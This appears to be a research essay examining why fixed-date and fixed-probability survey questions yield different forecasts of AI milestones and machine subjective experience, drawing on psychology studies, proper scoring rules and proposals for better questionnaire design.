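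A good explanation has to fit two different results. In the 2024 survey of subjective experience, the fixed-date version gave higher average probabilities for near years and lower ones for distant years. In ESPAI, the fixed-date version gave lower probabilities for both.

### The years on the list

A fixed-date question comes with a list of years, which respondents may take as a hint. Someone with no clear idea might assume the surveyors chose years for which the answer is uncertain, and spread their probability over all of them.

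Decision analysts often divide the possible outcomes into separate events and ask for the probability of each. Fox and Clemen (2005) found in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* that people's answers are biased towards giving every event the same probability. The three years in the 2024 survey divide the possibilities into four: an AI system with subjective experience exists already, first appears by 2034, first appears between then and 2100, or appears later or never. Giving each the same probability would make the cumulative probabilities 25% for 2024, 50% for 2034 and 75% for 2100. Most people whose answers moved partway towards these numbers would overstate the probability for near years and understate it for distant ones.

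The effect depends on which years the surveyors choose. If the list were 2030, 2035 and 2040, dividing the probability equally among the four periods those years create would give a 75% chance of conscious AI by 2040, so the same bias would make it seem much closer.

The first year on a list may also influence answers more than the later years do. Rappange, van Exel and Brouwer (2016), in *A short note on measuring subjective life expectancy*, asked a Dutch sample how likely they were to live to several ages. The list began at 60 for people in their fifties and at 70 for people in their sixties. Both groups gave almost the same probability for the first age, and their answers then fell along very similar curves, ten years apart. Rappange and colleagues say this could reflect a rational shift in expectations or anchoring. Someone who has reached 65 can expect to die at a slightly older age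 than someone who is 55, but not ten years older, so anchoring probably played some part.

Anchoring could help explain why the median researcher gave subjective experience a 25% chance within 10 years but gave HLMI only 10%. Ten years was the shortest of the three periods in the HLMI question, but the second date, after 2024, in the subjective experience question. The 25% is close to the 30% that researchers gave for the second HLMI period, 20 years. If respondents answered in date order, starting low and raising the probability by a comfortable amount each time, a date's position on the list would affect the probability they gave it. But the FAOL respondents gave only 2% for their second period, so people with firmer views seem not to answer this way.

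### Years placed too close together

In a fixed-probability question, the years for 10% and 90% mark the ends of a range that should contain the true date 80% of the time. People tend to make such ranges too narrow. Haran's dissertation on the subject cites research in which people gave ranges they were 90% sure of, but the ranges typically contained the right answer about half the time. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* notes that the same bias appears in forecasts of real uncertain quantities.

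Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, asked participants for facts such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. Participants were substantially overconfident when they gave a range, but much less so when they chose between two possible answers. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) had reported a similar contrast between giving a range and judging whether a quantity exceeds a given value. However, their two tasks differed in more than one way, because a range has two ends and each judgment concerned only one value.

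Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, removed that difference. Twenty students gave ranges for the populations of countries, 40 ranges at each of three levels of certainty (50%, 75% and 100%). Another 20 students each received the ranges from one student in the first group and judged how likely each range was to contain the right figure. The judges' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, significantly less than in the group that produced the ranges (p = 0.004). When the judges then produced their own ranges, they became much more overconfident, so the difference came from the task rather than from the people.

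Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) confirmed this in two further experiments, reported in *Subjective Probability Intervals*. Overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged ranges they were given instead of producing their own.

Hansson and colleagues explain the difference without assuming any bias in how people remember or reason. Suppose you don't know the population of Burma, but you can recall the populations of four other Asian countries. To judge how likely a given range is to contain Burma's population, you count how many of the four fall inside it. The share in a small sample is right on average, so your probability will be roughly right too. To produce a range yourself, you use the spread of the four populations, but a small sample usually has less spread than the whole group, and its centre may also be in the wrong place. With four countries, a range that should contain half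 of all the values contains only 39% of them even when its centre is right, and 34% when the centre can be off as well.

The error is larger for ranges that are meant to be certain. In a computer simulation, when a person recalls three countries and gives a "100% certain" range, the range contains the right figure only about half the time.

A forecaster of machine consciousness could make the same mistake with imagined scenarios. If she can think of only three ways it might happen, in 2040, 2060 and 2080, the rule used in the simulation would give 2044 as her 10% year and 2076 as her 90% year. Neither year would reflect routes she hasn't thought of. This is speculative, because the experiments used quantities for which people know similar cases, and nobody knows of a comparable case for machine consciousness.

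*A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) provides some support for the idea that people leave possibilities out. Participants saw the whole range of possible answers, divided into intervals, and gave a probability for each. This significantly reduced overconfidence in three experiments. A bias towards giving each interval an equal probability could also have widened the answers, but the benefit did not depend on how finely the experimenters divided the range, which makes that explanation less likely.

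People may also ignore the probability in the question. *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain* (Teigen and Jørgensen, 2005) reports five experiments in which people gave ranges of about the same width whether the instructions called for high or low confidence. When people rated their confidence in "90%" ranges, it could be 50% or lower. A respondent who ignores the probability would give nearly the same year for 90% as for 75%.

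These results may exaggerate the problem for AI surveys. Teigen and Jørgensen suggest that separate "more than" and "less than" questions produce wider ranges, and AI surveys already ask separately for each year. The experiment by Abbas and colleagues is closer to AI surveys because both of its methods asked for single points on a cumulative curve. Fixing the values gave only slightly more accurate and precise estimates than fixing the probabilities. Using a probability wheel may have been easier than typing a year unaided.

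If this explanation is right, the fixed-probability version makes the 10% year too late and the 90% year too early but leaves the 50% year about right. The fixed-date version would then give higher probabilities for near years and lower ones for distant years than the fixed-probability version, and the two curves would cross near 50%.

### When 50% means "no idea"

The fixed-date version has its own source of error, because people often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, and some of them type 50%. Surveys about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, get suspiciously many answers of exactly 50%, and Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) investigated why in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*. In their two studies, the excess appeared when people could write any number and disappeared when they chose from a scale with explicit options.

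People who answer 50% do not always mean an even chance. *Die-by framing both lengthens and shortens life* (Comerford and Robinson, 2017) reports on the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey of older people. In 2006, 23% of those who answered gave themselves a 50% chance of living to 75. In a follow-up question, only 37% of that group said they were equally likely to die before and after that age, so about one in seven of all the answers was a 50% that did not mean an even chance. Another 20% of answers were exactly 0% or 100%.

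An excess of this size changes the mean more than the median. Suppose 100 people all believe an event is 10% likely by 2034, but 15 of them answer 50% because they feel unsure. The mean rises to 16%, while the median stays at 10%. If all 100 believed the event was 90% likely by 2100 and the same 15 answered 50%, the mean would fall to 84%.

People with a definite belief may also give probabilities that are too close to the middle. *Cognition, Optimism, and the Formation of Age-Dependent Survival Beliefs* (Grevenbrock et al., 2020) compared Health and Retirement Study participants' beliefs about their survival with objective estimates. The beliefs varied too little with their actual chances, especially at older ages, so people with a low chance of surviving tended to overestimate it. The paper attributes this to insensitivity to likelihood rather than to growing optimism.

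More recent work suggests that numbers can also reduce the excess of answers at 50%. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared probabilities presented in words, in numbers or in both, in an experiment with 1,202 people. The excess was smaller when the message included a number. However, participants were interpreting someone else's forecast, which is easier than making one.

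Dreksler and colleagues explained their scale to respondents, which may have discouraged some people from using 50% to mean "no idea". Respondents were unsure of their forecasts. The median researcher rated their confidence in their own forecasts at 51% on a scale from 0% to 100%, and the median member of the public at 52%, though some of these ratings may also have meant "no idea".

A drift towards 50% would make the fixed-date curve too flat, with probabilities too high for near years and too low for distant ones. The two curves would cross in the same way if people placed their 10% and 90% years too close together, which would make the fixed-probability curve too steep. We therefore can't tell from the crossing in the 2024 survey which of these errors occurred, or whether both did.

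### Taking the event for granted

Some people in the fixed-probability version of the 2024 survey may have assumed that conscious AI will arrive and estimated only when. The wording may encourage this assumption, since "In what year will this be 50% likely?" suggests more strongly than "How likely is this by 2050?" that the event will eventually happen.

This mistake makes fixed-probability forecasts too early at every probability level, so fixed-date forecasts look late by comparison. It could happen even in a survey with a "never" option, because people who assume the event will happen have no reason to choose "never".

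No experiment in this literature isolates the effect of that assumption. Studies of life expectancy come closest, but there the assumption is correct because everyone dies. They do show how much answers depend on which outcome the question names.

Payne, Sagara and colleagues (2013), in *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief*, asked some people for the chance that they would live to various ages and others for the chance that they would die by those ages. Across three studies with 2,300 respondents, the "live to" answers implied lives 7 to 9 years longer than the "die by" answers did. One explanation is that people search their memory for reasons why the outcome in the question might happen. Comerford and Robinson note that other researchers replicated the effect in samples of 2,000 people in the Netherlands and in Australia. However, *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income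 Countries* describes earlier results on survival and mortality wording as mixed.

A fixed-date question about AI resembles the "die by" version, since both ask whether an event will happen by a certain time. If people think of reasons why conscious AI might arrive by 2050, their probabilities should rise and their forecasts should look earlier, but AI Impacts found that fixed-date questions produced later forecasts.

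Comerford and Robinson also compared probabilities with direct estimates of age. Each of their 417 British participants answered one of four versions of the question. The table shows the life expectancy from each version relative to the answers to "what age will you live to?", calculated from the rounded differences they report.

| Wording | Asked for an age | Asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
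| Live to | Starting point | About the same |
| Die by | 3 years longer | About 6 years shorter |

With the "die by" wording, people who gave probabilities expected to die nine years earlier than people who gave an age. With the "live to" wording, the two formats gave nearly the same answer. When Comerford and Robinson repeated the age questions in a representative British survey, they again found that people expected to live slightly longer with the "die by" wording (83.5 years against 81.7). They could not fully explain this difference.

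Rappange and colleagues used the "live to" wording and asked the same people for both an age and probabilities. The 737 people in their analysis expected on average to live to 80.2, but the probabilities they gave fell to 50% at 83.6. Asking for probabilities can therefore make an event look earlier, later or neither, depending on the wording, so the tendency that AI Impacts calls chance date bias is not a general rule. A weakness of the comparison is that the age questions didn't mention a probability, so some people may have given their most likely age of death rather than the age they had an even chance of reaching.

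People may also report every probability a little too high or too low. Comerford and Robinson imagine someone who always adds 5 points. If she thinks she has a 15% chance of being alive at some age, she says 20%. If she is asked about dying by that age instead, she says 90% rather than 85%, which implies only a 10% chance of being alive. Someone who reported every probability too low would give fixed-date forecasts that look late at every date, as in ESPAI. To detect this, a survey could ask other respondents how likely it is that HLMI will *not* exist by a given year. If people report too low, the average answers to the two questions would add up to less than 100%.

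### How long, or how much?

Fixed-date questions may also lead people to think about progress differently. Asking how long a task will take is different from asking how much of it someone can finish in a week, although both answers depend on the same rate of work.

In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik gave 54 staff at a web development company a description of a software project. One group estimated the total working time. The other first estimated how many of the features the company could finish in 30 hours, and then how long the rest would take. The median total was 220 hours in the first group and 85 in the second. In a second study, with other software professionals, the corresponding figures were 200 and 120 hours, but a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.19).

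The length of the period in the question also mattered. Students estimated how long a friend would need to copy 24 pages by hand. Those first asked how much she could copy in half an hour gave a median total of 270 minutes, and those first asked about two hours gave 420. The median estimate was that the friend could copy four pages in half an hour but only eight in two hours. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik think the short period probably acted as an anchor, or that the first estimate set an unrealistic pace for the rest.

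When people estimate how long a task will take, they usually expect to work faster on large tasks than on small ones. In four further studies, Halkjelsvik, Jørgensen and Teigen (2011, *To Read Two Pages, I Need 5 Minutes*) found that this error reverses when people are given a fixed time and asked how much work they will do. They then expect to work faster in short periods than in long ones. Both errors could arise because people underestimate large amounts of time or work relative to small ones.

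If AI researchers similarly overestimate what the field can do in a short time, they should give high probabilities for near years when asked about fixed dates, and the effect should fade for distant years. The analogy is loose, because survey respondents give a probability rather than an amount of progress.

The way a survey expresses time may matter too. Faro, Tetik and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Frames of Life Expectancy*, found that "34 more years" feels shorter than "until the age of 84". ESPAI counts years from now, while the 2024 survey used calendar years. If 10 years feels shorter than the time until 2034, that might be another reason researchers gave HLMI a lower probability over that period. This difference can't easily explain the format effect within ESPAI, because both of its versions count years from now.

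### Comparing the predictions with the surveys

The table shows how the fixed-date probabilities should compare with the fixed-probability version under each explanation.

| Explanation | Near years | Distant years | Subjective experience | HLMI and FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People give each period on the list an equal share | Higher | Lower | Fits | Distant years at most |
| People place the 10% and 90% years too close together | Higher | Lower | Fits | Distant years only |
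| Probabilities drift towards 50% | Higher | Lower | Fits | Distant years only |
| "In what year" takes the event for granted | Lower | Lower | Distant years only | Fits |
| People overestimate what can happen in a short time | Higher | Little difference | Near years only | Does not fit |

Several explanations predict the same direction of difference between the two kinds of answers, so direction alone is a weak test of them. The size of the difference can be tested too. If the median years from the fixed-probability versions are what researchers really believe, drawing straight lines between those years shows roughly what probabilities they should have given in the fixed-date versions.

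| Forecast | Expected answer | Median fixed-date answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective experience by 2034 | 18% | 25% |
| Subjective experience by 2100 | 90% | 70% |
| HLMI within 10 years | 23% | 10% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 50% | 30% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 77% | 50% |
| FAOL within 50 years | 23% | 10% |

For subjective experience, both answers moved towards 50%. The answers for HLMI within 10 years and FAOL within 50 years moved away from 50%, and the answer for HLMI within 20 years fell from 50%. A drift towards the middle cannot explain these last three changes.

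A bias toward equal shares doesn't explain the HLMI answers either. It would produce almost exactly the expected answers of 23%, 50% and 77%, but the actual answers were 13, 20 and 27 points lower.

For HLMI, the 10% and 50% years that people named were both much earlier than in the fixed-date version. Assuming that the fixed-date answers are accurate and that the named years are too close together also doesn't fully explain this difference, because that mistake should make the 10% year too late and leave the 50% year about right.

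The other FAOL medians, 0% within 10 years and 2% within 20, are further evidence against a general pull to the middle, as is researchers' median of 1% for subjective experience already existing in 2024. A minority could still have typed 50% to mean "no idea". Researchers' mean for 2024 was 12%, far above the median, but we would need the individual answers to know how much of that came from people who typed 50%.

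Taking the event for granted fits the direction of the HLMI results, but the effect would have to be very large. The fixed-date answers are 43%, 60% and 65% of the expected ones. If this were the only cause, all three percentages should equal the probability that HLMI will ever exist, so researchers would have to put the probability of "never" between 35% and 57%. That seems too high, since they were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The format effect also appears among the earliest HLMI forecasts, where a fixed-date answer of 95% within 40 years leaves at most 5% for "never".

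The contrast between the surveys is also hard to explain this way. The correction for "never" showed that if respondents forget their doubts about whether AI will ever have subjective experience, this could explain the gap between the formats at 2100, but not the higher fixed-date answers for 2034.

A combination of two effects could fit both surveys. One might lower all fixed-date answers, while the other flattens the curve, and does so more strongly for subjective experience. But two effects of unknown strength could fit almost any pair of curves, so this remains a guess until someone measures each effect separately.

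### An experiment to separate the explanations

No AI survey has isolated any of these explanations. In both ESPAI and the 2024 survey, switching formats changed the wording, the numbers on the page and the kind of answer at once. A better experiment would randomly assign researchers to versions that differ in only one feature.

| Change to the question | Result that would support an explanation |
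|---|---|
| List 2050 after 2030 and 2040, or before 2100 and 2200 | People give 2050 a higher probability when it comes last, which suggests they are spreading probability over the list |
| Ask for the years of 25% and 75% likelihood instead of 10% and 90% | The years barely change, which suggests that people ignore the stated probability |
| Ask people to choose between "conscious AI by 2050" and a wheel with a known chance of winning | The choices imply probabilities further from 50% than typed answers do, which suggests that typed answers drift to the middle |
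| First ask how likely the event is ever to happen, then ask for the year, "if any" | People name later years, which suggests they had taken the event for granted |
| Ask how likely it is that the event will *not* have happened by 2050 | The answers to the two opposite questions don't add up to 100% on average, which suggests biased reporting or an effect of naming one outcome |

Surveyors could also ask everyone who answers 50% what they meant. Similarly, in *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next 10 years, and whether their answer was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. If the crossing shrank when analysts excluded the answers that meant "don't know", those answers would be part of the cause.

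An experiment like this would need many respondents because researchers disagree widely. Their fixed-date answers for 2100 had a standard deviation of 34 points. With that much variation, each version would need about 190 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Seven versions could cover the changes in the table and the standard questions for comparison, which would require about 1,330 people in total.

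Doubling the sample to about 2,660, slightly fewer people than took part in the 2023 ESPAI, would let the experiment cover both HLMI and subjective experience. This would be worth doing because nobody yet knows whether the curves cross for subjective experience because of the subject or the questionnaire. The two surveys asked about different events, listed different years and expressed time differently.

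## Which question gives the better forecast, and how to ask when nobody can check

To find out which format gives better forecasts, analysts have to compare the forecasts with what happened, scoring probabilities and years on equal terms. Even a full explanation of why the formats give different answers would not show which one to trust. Analysts can make this comparison for AI capabilities, because people can see when those arrive, but it is much harder for subjective experience, which might arrive without anyone being able to confirm it.

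### Scoring a probability, a year and a whole curve

The usual measure for a fixed-date answer is the Brier score. If p is the probability someone gave, and o is 1 if the event had happened by the date in the question and 0 if it hadn't, then:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and an answer of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The Brier score is "proper", meaning that people get the best score on average by giving the probability they believe. Suppose someone thinks an event is 70% likely. If she says 70%, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, but if she exaggerates and says 90%, she can expect 0.25. The Brier score encourages honesty only if her reward is the score itself, and *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) states the same condition for a related rule. In a contest with a single prize, an extreme answer may give her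 a better chance of winning.

For a fixed-probability answer, analysts can use the quantile score, also called the pinball score. If someone named year q for probability p, and the event happened in year T, then:

Quantile score = p × (T − q) if the event came after year q

Quantile score = (1 − p) × (q − T) if it came in year q or earlier

On the 90% question, the score therefore penalizes a year that turns out too early nine times as heavily as one that is too late by the same amount. This score is proper too. Moving an answer one year later adds 1 − p to the penalty if the event has already happened by then and subtracts p if it hasn't, so the two effects balance when the chance that it has happened is exactly p.

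The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers a whole cumulative curve:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − o(t))² dt

Here o(t) is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards, so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every date. It also equals twice the average quantile score over all probabilities from 0 to 1. It therefore doesn't favour either format, as long as analysts can turn both sets of answers into curves. The score is in years, and someone who named a single year with certainty would score the number of years they missed by.

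One milestone in the 2016 ESPAI, sorting unfamiliar objects into classes, shows how the scores work. The blogger Scott Alexander judged in *Through a Glass Darkly* that AI reached it in 2021, five years after the survey. In the fixed-probability version, researchers' median answers were 2 years for a 10% chance, 4.5 years for 50% and 6.5 years for 90%. In the fixed-date version, researchers gave it a 50% chance by 2026, ten years after the survey.

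| Score | Fixed-probability version | Fixed-date version |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for the tenth year | 0.01 or less | 0.25 |
| Quantile score for 50% | 0.5 × (5 − 4.5) = 0.25 | 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 2.5 |
| CRPS, if each curve is a straight line | 0.8 years | 2.9 years |

The last row assumes that each group's probability rose steadily from zero in 2016, through its 50% point, to 100%. The fixed-probability answers were better on every measure, but this is only one milestone, and AI reached it fairly early.

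Ruth's curve levels off 15 points short of 100%. If an AI system with subjective experience appeared in 2040, that gap would add 0.0225 to her CRPS every year, without end. Analysts therefore have to stop the calculation at a fixed date, such as 2100, or anyone who gives "never" some probability will get an infinitely bad score.

### When the event has not happened yet

If an event hasn't happened by the date in the question, o is 0 and the Brier score for the fixed-date answer is final. The quantile score can't be calculated yet, because it depends on the year of the event. Leaving out pending events would bias the comparison toward the format with earlier forecasts, because the remaining events would all have happened early.

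Analysts can avoid this by picking a grading date and replacing any later year, whether forecast or outcome, with that date. The score remains proper because it depends only on what each forecast implied about the period up to the grading date. For example, suppose the grading date is early 2023, about 6.5 years after the 2016 survey. The researchers had put the 50% year for beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds 4 years away, and it had not happened by then, so that answer scores 0.5 × (6.5 − 4) = 1.25. They had put the 50% year for an AI-written bestseller 30 years away. Both that forecast and the unknown outcome become 6.5, so the score is zero so far. For whole curves, analysts can apply the same cutoff by computing the CRPS only up to the grading date.

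### Has anyone graded the two formats?

Nobody seems to have published a grading of the ESPAI milestone forecasts that scores each question format separately. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* states that its authors do not know whether one format is more accurate.

Levermore (2023), at Rethink Priorities, judged that 10 of the 32 narrow tasks in the 2016 survey had become feasible by February 2023, against about 9 that the surveyed researchers expected. He gave their median forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. The score would have been about 0.27 if they had put every milestone 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if they had brought every milestone closer by the same factor. A version of the analysis on the AI Impacts blog, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, gives 0.19 for the actual forecasts, 0.26 for the later dates and 0.27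 for the earlier ones.

These scores are less impressive than they look. Someone who knew nothing about the individual tasks and gave every milestone a 31% chance, the share that proved feasible, would have scored about 0.21. That comparison is a little unfair, since nobody in 2016 knew what the share would be. Levermore's method also counted against the researchers, because he used the lower probability when the grading date fell between two of their answers. For example, a milestone with a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10 counted as 10%.

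More importantly, Levermore graded only the fixed-probability answers. The earliest date in the fixed-date version was ten years after the survey and had not yet arrived. His test with later forecasts cannot substitute for grading the fixed-date answers, because those were not always later. Of the ten narrow tasks he compared, the fixed-date forecast was later for five, the same for three and earlier for two.

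The ten-year date passed in 2026, so the two groups' forecasts can now be compared directly, and for many milestones this requires no fitted curves. In Levermore's table, the median year of 50% likelihood was exactly ten years away for 15 of the 32 milestones. The fixed-probability group therefore scores 0.25 on each of these, whether or not AI reached it. The fixed-date group does better only if it gave high probabilities to the milestones that AI reached and low probabilities to the others.

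For a song good enough for the US top forty, the median fixed-date answer was 27.5%. That scores 0.08 if AI had not reached the milestone after ten years and 0.53 if it had. If the fixed-date group had given 27.5% to all 15 milestones, its average score would beat 0.25 as long as AI had reached no more than five of them. Levermore had already counted six by early 2023. But the group's actual answers varied, and of the five milestones for which he found later fixed-date forecasts, AI had reached only two by then, transcribing speech and explaining its moves in a game. Either question could still score better, depending on what judges decide about the other three.

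To grade the forecasts properly, several judges who have not seen them would first decide when each milestone became feasible. In ESPAI, that means one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. This takes a lot of judgment. Levermore thought the true number of milestones feasible by February 2023 could be anywhere from 7 to 15. With only 15 milestones, changing the verdict on one with a 27.5% forecast would move the average score for fixed-date forecasts by 0.03, which is as large as many plausible differences between the formats.

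Analysts would then score each format's individual answers as well as its medians, because scattered answers can still have a good median. They should also account for one AI system meeting several related milestones. According to Alexander, his judges ruled that ChatGPT alone met five. Counting those as five independent successes for the format with earlier forecasts would make analysts much too confident in the result.

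More data will come slowly, because the first dates in the 2023 survey's fixed-date version will not arrive until 2033. In the meantime, anyone could score fitted curves for the years since 2023, because *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a forum post about the survey, links to the full set of anonymised responses.

### Why "earlier was right" would not settle it

If the fixed-probability answers score better because they were earlier, this might mean only that AI progressed faster than most people expected. A survey that made everyone answer "next year" would also score well in a period of rapid progress, but it would not be a good way to measure beliefs.

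A question format is well calibrated if its 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time, in both fast and slow areas of technology. The 2016 milestones include both. Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. If one format did better in both groups, that would be good evidence that it measures beliefs more accurately. If it did better only on text and code, that would probably be because its forecasts put milestones earlier.

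Grading forecasts too soon can also make them look biased toward late dates. Alexander found that researchers in 2016 had dated six milestones too early and six too late, while those in 2022 had dated nine too late and none too early. But he was writing in 2023, and the earliest 50% date in the 2022 answers was 2024, so no forecast from that survey could yet have proved too early. The nine late forecasts are still a failure, since three of them were for things AI had already done, although they don't show what proportion of the 2022 forecasts will turn out too late.

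Even within a single year, higher forecasts may be better on some questions but not others. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters were about right on AI benchmarks in 2025, underestimated revenue growth, and overestimated public attention to AI.

The advice to use whichever question format gives earlier forecasts is hard to apply to subjective experience. The two curves in the 2024 survey cross, so following the advice would mean switching formats in the middle of the century. Fast progress in capabilities also matters less if the main doubt is whether computers can have experiences at all. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance that they can't should not change that figure because AI learned to write essays sooner than expected.

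### When the outcome may stay unknown

The median respondent in both groups of the 2024 survey gave a 60% chance that people could tell if an AI system had subjective experience. Proper scoring might still work under that uncertainty. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that a proper score rewards honesty even if the answer has only some chance of being checked. That chance multiplies the expected score of every possible answer by the same number, so it does not change which answer is best.

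Scoring just the forecasts that can be checked works only if the chance of checking is the same whatever the truth is, which is doubtful here. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI system with subjective experience will exist by 2050. If one does, she thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody will confirm it. If none does, she thinks there is only a 20% chance that anybody will be able to establish that. When she is scored, the answer is "yes" with probability (0.3 × 0.6)/(0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 56%. Her best answer is therefore 56%, although she believes 30%. If nobody could ever confirm a "no", her best answer would be 100%.

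Rewards are also hard to use for distant dates, because few people answering today will be alive to collect one in 2100. Survey researchers have therefore looked for substitutes they can check sooner.

### Consensus and indicators

One substitute is to ask when most experts will agree that an AI system has subjective experience. Like the Metaculus questions about individual philosophers, this asks for a forecast of opinions. If the first such system appears in 2045 and experts take thirty years to agree, a perfect forecaster would answer 2075. Experts could also agree before any system has subjective experience, if they give too much weight to fluent conversation.

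Another option is to agree on indicators in advance. Dreksler and colleagues note that researchers have begun to propose technical ones. For example, global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when a central system broadcasts it to many specialised parts of the mind. One indicator could therefore be whether an AI system has such a mechanism, which engineers could check by examining its design. A forecast about indicators predicts when people will build systems with certain features, and it is only as informative about experience as the theory behind the indicators. Developers could also add or avoid these features because of how others would interpret them.

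Indicators based on what AI can do are even harder to interpret, because people disagree about which capabilities require subjective experience. Most of the public in the 2024 survey thought an AI system would need it to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. No majority of the AI researchers thought this about any capability that the survey listed. Many members of the public would therefore take a competent AI judge as a sign that AI had subjective experience, while most researchers would not.

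### Predicting other people's answers

When there is no outcome to check forecasts against, surveyors can compare respondents' answers with one another. Lehmann reviews more than 25 ways of doing this. The simplest is to reward people for giving the same answer, but this discourages them from reporting specialist knowledge, which is the main reason for asking experts. For example, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture does better to write "lynx", because that is what others will write.

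Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, reduces this problem by using groups. The surveyor randomly divides respondents into groups and rewards each group's members according to how close their median answer is to another group's. If people expect the other group's median to be close to the truth, their best strategy is to look for the truth themselves.

Karger and colleagues tested the idea by giving ten forecasting tasks to 1,284 people from Prolific. Some received no reward for accuracy, some were rewarded under a proper scoring rule, and some were told that they would earn most by predicting the answers of superforecasters. The last group's answers were significantly more accurate than those of the unrewarded group. Lehmann points out that this differs from the original idea, because the reference group was a separate team of proven forecasters rather than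 half of the same sample. Researchers could not use that design in a consciousness survey, because nobody has a record of correctly dating the arrival of conscious machines.

Other evidence is mixed. Lehmann describes an experiment on unlikely events in which scoring people against a combination of others' answers improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did. In a study of Australian film revenues, people who earned more for being close to the median answer did better than random guessing, but much worse than when they were scored against real revenues. They answered different questions under the two scoring methods, so the questions rather than the scoring may explain the difference.

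Reciprocal scoring, which rewards respondents for matching others' answers, would not remove the format effect and could make it harder to correct. If everyone receives the fixed-probability version, a respondent whose own year for 90% likelihood is 2150 but who expects the others to say 2100 will expect to earn more by saying 2100 too. Comparing her with a group that answered in the other format would bring the two sets of answers closer, but they could converge on the wrong forecast. People may also misjudge what others think. Respondents in the 2024 survey tended to guess medians that were earlier than the real ones.

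The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks each person for two things: an answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. The score for choosing an answer is:

ln (actual share who chose it ÷ average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, and a second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. Suppose the question is whether an AI system with subjective experience will exist by 2050. If 30% say yes and people predicted 20% on average, everyone who said yes gains ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If 70% say no and people predicted 80% on average, everyone who said no loses about 0.13.

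The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the answer is yes will expect "yes" to be more common than people in general predict, so she can expect a higher score for saying it. Under Prelec's assumptions, honesty is the best strategy if everyone else is honest too. But an answer can be more popular than predicted and still be wrong, so the score measures sincerity rather than accuracy.

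People with vague beliefs can give conflicting answers without lying, so insincerity is probably not the main problem in these surveys. A reward could make respondents think harder, but only if they understood how to earn it. Lehmann concludes that surveyors should not yet rely on these methods, because evidence that they work is sparse and weak, and most are too complicated for respondents to follow.

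### Splitting the question

A third approach separates what people can eventually check from what they may never be able to. The forecaster estimates the chance that machines can have subjective experience in principle, then divides her confidence among theories of what it would require, and then estimates when somebody will build a system that meets each requirement. In symbols:

F(t) = P(possible) × Σ wᵢ Sᵢ(t)

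Here wᵢ is the probability that requirement i is the correct one, given that conscious machines are possible, and Sᵢ(t) is the probability that by year t someone will have built a system that meets it. The table shows an invented forecast for 2050.

| Requirement | Weight | Chance that somebody builds it by 2050 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A global workspace | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| A detailed simulation of a brain | 30% | 20% | 6% |
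| Something no current theory describes | 20% | 40% | 8% |

The products add up to 59%. If the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that conscious machines are possible, her overall probability is 0.8 × 59%, or about 47%.

Engineers can eventually check the first two figures in the third column, so surveyors could ask for them in both formats and find out which does better. This is the most useful feature of the approach because it tests accuracy on forecasts closely related to the real question. The weights and the 80% measure philosophical opinion, and scoring the engineering forecasts can't show whether those opinions are right. They also strongly affect the result. Raising the chance of a global workspace from 90% to 100% would add 4 percentage points to the overall forecast, but moving 20 points of weight from the first theory to the second would subtract 11.

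Splitting the question also has drawbacks. Theories overlap, a short list makes the options on it seem more likely than they are, and few AI researchers have a considered view of each theory. Splitting makes sense as a supplement to the direct question. Respondents can then compare their direct answer with the product of their answers to the parts.

### Improving the questionnaire

Surveyors can't yet choose between the formats by scoring forecasts, so they need a questionnaire that doesn't depend on that choice. Several changes would help, although the evidence for most of them is indirect.

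The first is to ask whether the event will ever happen before asking when. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) took a similar approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what skilled people do. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree it exists before 2100. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050. Half of 80% is 40%, so these answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, but a reader who saw just the year would assume 50%. Asking in this order makes the condition explicit, but no AI survey has tested whether it changes the dates people give.

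Surveys should also offer "never" as an answer for each probability, an option some of Müller and Bostrom's respondents used. Analysts should count those answers as later than any date instead of removing them. Surveys still need the "ever" question for people who take the event for granted.

The studies of life expectancy and decision analysis suggest that the choice of listed years affects people's answers. Drawing the years at random would show how much, and would give analysts many more points on the group's cumulative curve than three fixed years do. But fewer people would answer about each year, so every list should include one common year, such as 2050, for comparison with other surveys.

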